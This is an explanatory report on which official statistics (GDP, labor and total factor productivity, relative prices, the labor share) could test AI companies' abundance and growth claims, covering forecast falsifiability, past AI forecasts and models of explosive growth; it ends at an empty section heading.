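# Which Near-Term Measurements Would Confirm or Refute Claims of AI-Driven Abundance

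## Productivity, prices and income shares: the measurements explained

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies often make abundance claims, or statements that AI will make goods, services or intelligence far cheaper and more plentiful for most people. Some of these claims include a number, such as double-digit economic growth. Economists' forecasts differ widely. In the fast-transformation view, AI will soon lift growth far above anything rich countries have recorded. In the modest-gains view, it will add at most a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. In the delayed-gains view, a large productivity boom, comparable to past ones, will follow years of adjustment.

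Abundance covers how much an economy produces, what the products cost and who can afford them, so no agency publishes an index of it. Testing a claim of abundance requires separate predictions about growth, productivity, prices and incomes, some of which can fail while others hold.

### Output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians add up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms to make its product. A bakery that turns $40 of flour into $100 of bread adds $60. "Real" GDP leaves out the effect of inflation, and GDP growth normally means growth in real GDP. US quarterly figures are annualized unless marked otherwise, so growth of 0.5 percent from one quarter to the next appears in headlines as about 2 percent (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Quick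 Guide*, 2020).

Small differences in growth rates matter if they last, but the differences between the rival forecasts are larger. An economy that grows 2 percent a year is 22 percent larger after a decade. At 2.3 percent it is 26 percent larger, and at 10 percent it is about 2.6 times its starting size.

### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

GDP also rises when people work more. Labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, removes that effect. The usual US series covers the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of GDP. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households because, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Productivity Measures*, statisticians estimate output in those sectors mainly from labor costs, so measured productivity there can hardly grow. If a public school or a nonprofit hospital used AI to do twice as much with the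 same staff, the headline series would not show the gain.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Its growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of more labor and more capital, which is why economists also call it the residual. Older documents use the name multifactor productivity. The calculation, known as growth accounting, is:

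TFP growth = output growth − (labor share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

The labor share here is the part of total cost that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. In a hypothetical economy, output grows 3 percent, hours grow 1 percent and capital grows 4 percent, and the labor share is 60 percent. Labor productivity growth is roughly output growth minus hours growth, so 3 − 1 = 2 percent. TFP growth is 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = 3 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 0.8 percent.

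The other 1.2 points of labor productivity growth come from capital deepening, meaning more equipment, buildings and software per hour of work. Capital grew 3 points faster than hours, and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is how a building boom can raise labor productivity without raising TFP. Suppose that firms build data centers so fast that capital grows 7 percent instead of 4, and that the new capital is as productive as the old:

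| Invented case | Output | Hours | Capital | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Building boom, new capital in full use | 4.2 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Building boom, new capital idle | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

*Growth in percent per year.*

In the second row, workers produce more per hour only because each has more capital to work with. In the last row, firms have paid for capital that yields nothing yet, so total factor productivity (TFP) falls even though nobody's technology got worse. A disappointing TFP figure during an investment boom may therefore mean that the capital is wasted or that it has not yet become productive.

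The official accounts add a further component, labor composition, which measures shifts toward more educated or experienced workers. For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) split labor productivity growth of 2.2 percent into 0.9 percentage points from capital, 0.4 from labor composition and 0.8 from TFP. These sum to 2.1 because of rounding.

Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, calls TFP the more direct measure of what an economy can produce. It is also the more error-prone of the two. Using cost shares as weights assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), and any error in measuring capital becomes an error in TFP. If capital in the starting example had actually grown 5 percent, TFP growth would be 0.4 percent, half the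 published figure. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a research note from the US Federal Reserve, raises this concern about AI, whose gains statisticians may wrongly divide between capital deepening and TFP. Even a correct TFP figure does not isolate technology, since it also includes better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more productive firms.

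### Prices

A price index tracks the cost of a representative basket of purchases relative to a base period, when the index is set to 100. If the basket cost $200 in the base year and costs $206 now, the index is 103. The best-known US example is the consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what urban households buy.

Relative prices, meaning the price of one thing compared with the price of others, are more useful for testing abundance claims than the overall price index. If the fee for preparing a tax return rises 1 percent while prices in general rise 3 percent, tax preparation has become about 2 percent cheaper in relative terms. Central banks try to hold overall inflation near a target, commonly 2 percent, and can offset a general fall in prices with looser monetary policy. AI could therefore make many services much cheaper without any fall in the overall index.

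Price indexes also affect measured output, because statisticians often know only an industry's revenue and divide it by a price index to estimate how much the industry produced. Soto and colleagues warn that in services, where this is common, falling prices can distort measured output. Suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts at $1,000 each, and a year later uses AI to draft 100 of the same contracts at $700 each. The firm's measured output stays the same if the price index records the cut, but falls 30 percent if the index misses it. The accounts would then show a decline in output when the service had only become cheaper, as abundance claims predict.

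### The labor share

The labor share is the part of national or business income that workers receive as wages and benefits. It bears on the words "for most people" in the definition of an abundance claim because most people live mainly on pay. The share equals hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what businesses produce, divided by output per hour. If productivity grows 2 percent and this adjusted pay grows 1 percent, a labor share of 60 percent falls to about 59.4 percent. Workers in this example are better off, but the owners of capital are gaining faster, so the labor share can fall even while wages rise.

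The labor share is partly an estimate because self-employed people's income combines pay for work with a return on capital, such as a plumber's van and tools, and no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly release that reports both labor productivity and the labor share, assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly compensation as employees in their sector.

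### Publication dates and revisions

Two agencies produce nearly all of these figures, and they publish early estimates before the full data exist.

| Measurement | Agency | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Quarterly, about 30 days after the quarter ends | At about 60 and 90 days, then every fall, with a larger overhaul about every 5 years |
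| Labor productivity, labor share | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Quarterly, within 40 days | About 30 days later, then about 60 days after that, and again when GDP changes |
| TFP | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Yearly; the 2025 figure came out in March 2026 | In later years, as detailed data on capital arrive |
| Consumer prices | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly, about two weeks after the month ends | Normally none, apart from seasonal adjustment |

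Revisions are large relative to the effects in dispute. *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) puts the average change in quarterly GDP growth between the first and third estimates at 0.52 percentage points for 2000–2024. The average change between the first and latest available estimates was 1.2 points, although the early estimates got the direction of change right 95 percent of the time (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2023). Estimates of labor productivity growth are revised more. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for quarters from 2000 to 2015, the first estimate differed from the estimate five years later by an average of 1.64 points. More recently, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent in its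 March 5 *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release, but had revised it to 1.2 percent by November.

A single quarter's growth figure is almost useless for detecting an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point. Growth over four quarters is a better guide. Early revisions to it have been roughly a third as large as revisions to the annualized quarterly rate, mostly because annualizing a quarterly figure multiplies its errors by about four. Averages over several years are better still.

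Some later revisions reflect a change in what counts as output. In 1999, according to Glaser and colleagues, the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count software that firms write for their own use as output, which raised GDP significantly. A similar decision about AI could change the measured growth of the 2020s long afterward, so forecasters who want a clean test should say in advance which edition of the data they will use.

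The most detailed data on total factor productivity (TFP) are published last. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes*, the TFP estimate for the most recent year relies on 6 broad types of capital instead of the usual 90. The bureau did not publish 2023 TFP figures for detailed manufacturing industries until June 2026.

### What makes a measurement useful

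A measurement helps to choose between two hypotheses if its result is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result does not help to choose between them.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about simple legal documents such as wills: AI is making them much cheaper, or it is changing little. With invented probabilities, a survey finding that most law firms use AI might have a 90 percent chance under the first hypothesis and a 60 percent chance under the second, since firms may adopt a tool that has little effect on their prices. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If a one-third fall in the relative price of a will has a 40 percent chance under the first hypothesis and a 2 percent chance under the second, its ratio is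 20, so it would be much stronger evidence for the first hypothesis than the survey result.

Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds of the first hypothesis gives the updated odds. A reader who started at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, would move to about 27 percent after seeing only the survey, or about 83 percent after seeing only the price fall. If the price did not fall, the ratio would be 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61, and the reader would drop only to 13 percent. The price fall would be strong evidence for the first hypothesis, but its absence would be weak evidence against it, because the price would probably not fall even if the hypothesis were true.

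Likelihood ratios from several measurements can be multiplied only if the measurements are independent given the hypothesis. Labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) are not independent in this sense because both are calculated from the same estimates of output, so treating them as two separate confirmations counts some of the evidence twice.

The evidence must also arrive early enough to be useful. A leading indicator moves before the outcome one wants to predict, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Soto and colleagues order the public data on AI by when they expect effects to appear: first in the capabilities and cost of AI systems, then in investment and adoption by firms, then in productivity and the labor market. Data center construction is one of their leading indicators because a data center must be built before computers can be installed in it.

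Builders start construction before the demand for computing that they anticipate, and they can be wrong about that demand. Whether construction also leads productivity depends on what firms do with the computers, which is much of what the rival views disagree about. Early indicators often have this weakness. Heavy investment and wide adoption are likely under several of the views, so observing them tends to give likelihood ratios close to 1. Their absence would be more informative. Firms cannot get large gains from a technology they do not use, so a long stall in adoption would count heavily against the fast-transformation view.

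## What AI companies predict, and whether it could be proved wrong

Economists can check an abundance claim against official statistics only if the speaker has said how large the change will be, where and when it will happen, what it depends on, and how likely it is. AI companies' statements differ a lot in how much of this they include.

### What the companies have said

In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expects AI to enable "double-digit GDP growth, affordable and effective healthcare, and rapid scientific advancement". It did not name a country or year for this growth, or say how long it would last. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), where the prediction appears, is mainly about what OpenAI calls the capability overhang, the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people and countries get from them. OpenAI argued that the better society manages this gap, the more people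 will benefit.

In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). The only future date they give is March 2028, by when they believe AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. They give no date for any improvement in living standards. They compare AI to electricity and note that in the electric age, by the end of the 20th century, average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average real income by about 50 percent, but they offer no such figures for AI.

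In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar defines abundance more narrowly, as intelligence that keeps getting more capable, affordable and valuable to its users. The day before it was published, OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Friar argues that the price of a token is not the right measure, because customers want a contract reviewed or a support problem solved. She would count the full cost of a successful result, including retries, human oversight and errors.

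That cost is measurable, but it could fall a long way without making food, housing or medical care cheaper. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, again described AI's benefits mostly in terms of use and cost, citing more than a billion weekly users, 2.5 million business customers and a 20 percent cut in the cost of serving models.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects growth to come with serious disruption. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, he said that GDP growth of 5 to 10 percent could coincide with 10 percent unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. He also described a "nightmare" in which 10 million people, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, enjoy growth of as much as 50 percent while the rest of the country falls behind. He said government should help ensure that everyone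 shares in the growth. Amodei has also suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the technology site OODA Loop. An economy like the one he described at Davos would pass a GDP-based test but might not bring abundance to most people.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has been less specific. Early in 2026 he told *Fortune* that abundance would lead to a "kind of new renaissance" after a shakeout over the next ten years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). At Davos, he called the period after AGI "uncharted territory", according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

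Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, makes the most specific predictions and changes them often. On December 24, 2025, he posted that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. The post named no country, but ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, took it to mean the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that in January he said saving for retirement "won't matter" in 10 or 20 years. Kanchwala's *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'* reported that by July he was predicting money could be irrelevant by 2036.

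Musk's near-term growth forecasts had come down by September. On September 18 he guessed that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2 percent to about 4, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Twelve days later he guessed that real growth would be above 3.3 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Around the same time, after a White House meeting on AI, he called an age of abundance the "most likely outcome", as Kanchwala reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*.

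Musk's December and September forecasts are hard but not impossible to reconcile. The window he gave in December runs from late December 2026 to late June 2027. US GDP could grow at an annualized rate of 10 percent in one quarter and still grow only 4 percent over 2027 if the other three quarters averaged about 2 percent. Musk did not say whether a single quarter would count. One quarter of fast growth would be weak evidence anyway, since US GDP grew at an annualized rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after pandemic closures.

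| Claim | Quantity | Place | Date | Conditions | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026: double-digit growth | 10 percent or more | None | None | More benefit if society manages the overhang | "We expect" |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026: a faster economy, widely shared | None | None | None | "If we get this right" | None |
| OpenAI, July 2026: abundant intelligence | None | None | None | None | None |
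| Amodei, January 2026: high growth with high unemployment | 5 to 10 percent growth, 10 percent unemployment | None | None | None for growth; government action for sharing it | "Possible" |
| Hassabis, early 2026: a new renaissance | None | None | After about 10 years | None | None |
| Musk, December 2025: double-digit growth | 10 percent or more | US, by implication | By June 2027 | None | None |
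| Musk, September 18, 2026: growth doubles | About 4 percent | US | 2027 | None | "My guess" |
| Musk, September 30, 2026: faster real growth | Above 3.3 percent | US, by implication | 2027 | None | "My guess" |

No row has a numerical probability, and most lack a place or a date. A claim without a date can mean very different things. Around September 1, 2026, Musk told a meeting of G20 finance ministers and central bankers that AI might enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, according to the Chinese-language report by 杨, *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%*. That would add about 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 10 years, but only about 0.4 to 0.5 points if spread over 50, which is close to the pace that the modest-gains view expects for the next decade.

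A forecast can also be impossible to score because it doesn't say where it applies. In early 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged that this had largely come true at Anthropic, but that the share at most other businesses was about 20 to 40 percent.

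### Goals, conditional promises and forecasts

The three items in Altman and Pachocki's plan are goals, and missing a goal does not show that anyone held a false belief. The plan also makes a conditional promise that AI can bring prosperity to the many "if we get this right", a future that "will not happen automatically". Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at Google DeepMind, take a similar position in *Economic Policy for AGI*. They evaluate eleven policies for managing disruption from AI and argue that society has the tools to shape the outcome.

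A promise of the form "if A, then B" fails only when A happens and B does not. If prosperity does not spread, whoever made the promise can always answer that society did not get it right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, with conditional ones, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Everyone can observe the condition in his example. A company could also use an observable condition by naming a particular tax or benefit and predicting incomes with and without it.

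Musk's posts from September are actual forecasts, although the one about doubling growth combines two claims, that the US economy will grow 4 percent in 2027 and that AI will have doubled its growth rate. Anyone can check the first claim, but checking the second would require knowing what growth would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If growth were 3 percent, Musk could still say that AI had doubled it from 1.5 percent. His later forecast of more than 3.3 percent does not have this problem.

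OpenAI's "We expect" also reads as a forecast, but it includes no place or date, so there is no point at which it could be judged wrong. Amodei's remark at Davos is weaker still, because it is only a claim about what is possible, and almost no result could disprove that.

### Popper's test and its limits

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that observations can refute a general theory but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. On this view, a theory is worth testing because of what it rules out. A theory that fits every possible observation is unfalsifiable, and the observations that fit it are not evidence for it.

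Economic forecasts seldom rule anything out. A forecaster who gave an outcome a 70 percent chance was not necessarily wrong if it didn't happen. In practice, "proved wrong" has to mean that the observed results were much more probable under a rival claim, and readers can't calculate how much more without knowing what probabilities the original claim implies.

Side assumptions cause further trouble because every test of a theory also relies on them. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit. Popper accepted such added assumptions if they led to new predictions that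 could themselves fail.

Supporters of abundance claims could explain missing growth in many ways. Society may have mismanaged the capability overhang. AI agents may not yet work together well enough. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that transformation depends on thresholds in coordination as well as on the skill of individual systems. Or measured productivity may understate AI's effect at first, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. Any of these explanations may be correct, but abundance claims are easier to test if supporters say in advance, for example, how to recognize the coordination threshold and how soon growth should follow once AI has crossed it.

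### Altman's remark about falling GDP

Altman introduced another such assumption on March 11, 2026, at an infrastructure summit in Washington held by the investment company BlackRock. When his interviewer suggested that AI could greatly raise productivity, Altman agreed but said that people would have to change how they measure it. He could imagine that quality of life "goes up and up" while GDP, as currently measured, "goes down and down", according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He compared this to a very long period of deflation, or falling prices. Tangermann's *Big Spenders* reports that he had called AI "massively deflationary" at an earlier company event.

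Two months before the summit, OpenAI said it expected double-digit GDP growth. This does not strictly contradict Altman's statement, because he was describing a possibility. But anyone who accepts both as descriptions of abundance can no longer treat either a rise or a fall in GDP as evidence against it.

Whether the remark is economically plausible depends on whether Altman meant nominal or real GDP. Suppose an economy produces 10 percent more of everything and prices fall 20 percent. Nominal GDP, which is measured in current prices, falls 12 percent (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), while real GDP rises 10 percent. If Altman meant nominal GDP, the world he described is compatible with OpenAI's forecast, and the boom would appear in the usual growth statistics.

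A long fall in real GDP is harder to explain. Statisticians might miss many of the price cuts and so understate output. Free services might also replace paid ones. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 and has a free chatbot do its taxes, the $300 disappears from GDP while the family is no worse off. But the family will probably spend most of that money on something else, which adds it back to GDP. Real GDP would keep falling only if people kept buying and selling less, perhaps because they chose to work less and have more free time, or if the measurement errors kept growing.

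If real GDP did become unreliable in this way, official productivity figures would too. Several other tests would remain:

| Test | Does it survive Altman's remark? | What would count against abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | No | Nothing |
| Real GDP and productivity | Only if price indexes capture the price cuts | Several years of ordinary growth |
| Relative prices | Yes | Services that AI can perform become no cheaper compared with other things |
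| Real consumption, counted in units such as medical appointments or square feet of housing | Yes | Most households get no more than before |
| Health | Yes | No improvement in survival or years of healthy life |
| Free time | Yes | People work as many hours as before, or have free time only because they lost their jobs |

Counting consumption in physical units avoids the problem with price indexes, but it takes more work and misses improvements in quality. Health changes slowly and for many reasons besides AI. Relative prices are the most direct of the remaining tests, because cheap AI should affect the price of a legal document well before it affects life expectancy.

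In the remark, Altman also predicts that prices will fall for years, which counts in its favor by Popper's standard. Prices have not fallen so far. A standard measure of US inflation that excludes food and energy stood at 3.0 percent on September 30, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. However, Altman gave no date for deflation, and central banks try to prevent it.

### A vague claim rewritten as a question

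OpenAI's expectation of double-digit growth could become a question like this:

> Will US real GDP in any calendar year from 2028 through 2035 be at least 21 percent higher than it was two years earlier, according to the annual figures the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes in fall 2036? Probability: 60 percent.

The threshold equals 10 percent growth two years in a row, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Using two years keeps a recession rebound from counting as a boom. The question also specifies which edition of the data to use. The 60 percent is a placeholder for OpenAI's probability, because "expect" suggests a probability above one half but only OpenAI can say what it believes. If a skeptical economist gave the same event 1 percent, a yes would favor OpenAI's view by 60 to 1. A no would count only moderately against it, with a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.4.

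The final answer could take until 2036, so a second question should come due sooner. One candidate is whether US real GDP will be at least 4 percent higher in the fourth quarter of 2027 than a year earlier, according to the estimate published in March 2028. The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve officials' median projection in September was 2.4 percent for 2027, also measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. Someone who takes Musk's guess of "about 4 percent" literally might put the chance of a yes at 50 percent, and someone who trusts the Federal Reserve might put it at 5 percent. A yes would then be 10 times as likely under Musk's view as under the Federal Reserve's, but it would not show that AI caused the growth or that most people gained. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have made an actual bet on US productivity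 growth.

### When a mission need not be a forecast

The companies have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that a mission is a commitment rather than a prediction. Doctors who set out to eradicate a disease are not predicting success, and asking them for a probability would miss the point. OpenAI quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that "the best way to predict the future is to invent it". The result also depends on decisions that governments, customers and competitors haven't made yet, so any number a company published now would partly be a guess about those decisions.

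This reply holds when a company states an aim and lets others judge it by its conduct. Friar suggested suitable measures for OpenAI in July: how much useful work its AI makes possible, how efficiently the company delivers it, and how widely people can share the benefits. By these standards, OpenAI's price cuts count in its favor even if they never raise GDP. But she set no targets, so it is unclear what performance would count as failure.

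The reply does not hold when someone uses the statement to persuade others to take a risk. Investors who finance data centers, a government that plans its budget around faster growth and a worker who stops saving for retirement on Musk's advice all lose if abundance does not come. They need to know how likely it is and when to expect it. The reply also does not cover the words "We expect", which express a belief about the future and not only an intention. At the end of the BlackRock event, Altman and his interviewer agreed to meet again in five years to see where things stood, but neither said what they would measure.

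### How past AI forecasts have fared

AI companies' leaders might deserve some trust if their earlier forecasts turned out well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

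Todd was also too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. According to Friar, an internal OpenAI model had produced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, by September 2026.

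Some forecasters came closer over shorter periods. The research organization Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in a survey about 2025 progress was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. Company leaders have sometimes been far off. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) noted that his forecasts were often premature, citing self-driving Teslas and flights to Mars.

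Todd's results are good evidence that people who dismissed the companies' forecasts of AI capability were wrong, but they are much weaker evidence about abundance. Todd and most other forecasters had not expected large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd writes that none have appeared. The lack of large effects so far is consistent with the modest-gains view, the delayed-gains view, and any version of the fast-transformation view in which growth takes off later.

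Revenue has the same limitation. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. This shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but some of the money may have moved from other software or wages. Even if every customer were American, $100 billion would be about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Revenue could grow tenfold without showing whether most households can afford more than before.

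## The case for growth far beyond the historical range

Some economists take seriously the possibility of growth even faster than the companies' double-digit figures. They call growth explosive when gross world product, the output of all countries combined, rises more than 30 percent in a year, roughly ten times the usual pace. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They also cite a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, who tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out the conditions for such growth without estimating its likelihood.

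These works explain how growth could rise far beyond the historical range, but they do little to show that it will happen soon. People who expect a fast transformation base their timing mostly on recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Labor that can be multiplied like capital

A trucking company with one driver gains little from buying a second truck, and an economy can't produce more workers the way it produces more trucks. Trammell and Korinek explain that long-run growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, and that this technology has improved by about 2 percent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

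Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, put this in a longer history. Before industry, land was the bottleneck, and population could grow to fill it. In the industrial age people could build capital quickly, and labor became the bottleneck. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, labor would become reproducible too. An economy could invest part of its output in machines, then use the extra output to build still more machines. In the simplest version, where machines do nearly all the work:

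growth = (share of output saved × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Suppose people save and invest a fifth of output, each dollar of capital yields a dollar of output a year, and depreciation, the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, is 5 percent. An economy with $100 of machines produces $100, invests $20 in new machines and loses $5 of machines to depreciation, so it starts the next year with $115 of machines. It grows 15 percent a year and doubles in about five years, without any new inventions.

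| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with a fifth of output saved |
|---|---|
| $0.25 | 0 percent |
| $0.40 | 3 percent |
| $1.00 | 15 percent |
| $1.75 | 30 percent |

US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, so the ratio of output to capital is about 0.4. At that ratio the formula gives only 3 percent growth. That output also requires the work of about 165 million people. To reach 15 percent growth, machines alone would have to produce about two and a half times as much per dollar of capital as machines and people now produce together. Very fast growth therefore requires machines that are cheap as well as able to replace workers.

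Erdil and Besiroglu argue that machines able to do human work might be cheap enough to push growth far beyond its historical range. One estimate of the human brain's computing speed is 10^15 operations per second, and in 2023 hardware that fast cost about $15,000. The average US worker earns roughly $105,000 a year in pay and benefits (60 percent of output per worker), so a $15,000 machine that did the same job would pay for itself in about two months. The return would fall as the number of machines grew, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's model growth still exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than $15,000 and people save a fifth of output.

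This figure is uncertain. If the brain is ten times faster than assumed, which is also a credible estimate, an AI worker would have cost $150,000 at 2023 prices, and the authors consider explosive growth unlikely at that cost. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years. If that continues, a tenfold gap would close in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies (an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000) and any rise in chip prices from the extra demand. Most importantly, it assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

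Natural resources could also limit growth, since nobody can manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to Earth. In their model with a 5 percent land share, growth settles at a steady rate instead of accelerating forever. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would then support growth of about 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income.

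Even a one-time gain in output would look like explosive growth if it came quickly enough. A tenfold rise over eight years means growth of about 33 percent a year during that period, even if growth then returns to normal. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than the others, because the same rise could take many decades.

### AI that speeds up research

Fast growth could also come from AI doing research. The idea is old. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, quote the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that an "ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines". But new ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so better machines may not make research faster. Economists often write this as:

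growth of technology ∝ R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers. If machines do it, R grows with output because a richer economy can buy more machines. Output in turn grows with A, so the growth of technology depends on A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though machines are doing the research.

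The ratio λ/β must therefore exceed 1. Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of this ratio. The last column below assumes that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1).

| Field | Estimate of λ/β | Pace of progress after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | About 1/3 | A quarter of the old pace |
| The same, corrected for a fall in researchers' average ability | About 3/5 | About 0.6 times |
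| AI software | Above 1 | Faster than before |
| Semiconductors | About 5 | About 1.7 times |

The estimates for software and semiconductors are probably too high because they assume that those fields do not benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. Still, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion about software. It suggests that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far better ones within months, even without more computing power.

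For the whole economy, automating research alone would not be enough at a ratio of about 1/3. Automating production as well could be enough, because every gain in technology would then also raise the number of machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, growth becomes explosive if the sum of λ/β and the share of production that comes from inputs people can multiply is greater than 1. They use 0.32 for λ/β, so if capital accounts for 40 percent of production, the sum is 0.72. It would pass 1 if machines took over enough work to raise that share above 68 percent, which in a competitive economy would mean a labor share below about 32 percent.

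In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research fields that help one another, so that better software can speed up chip design and better chips can speed up everything else. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite by then. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

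Computing power is one reason to expect research to change before the rest of the economy does. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, but only 6 percent of the US labor force, or perhaps a quarter if the machines worked around the clock. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64.

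### Evidence from AI companies

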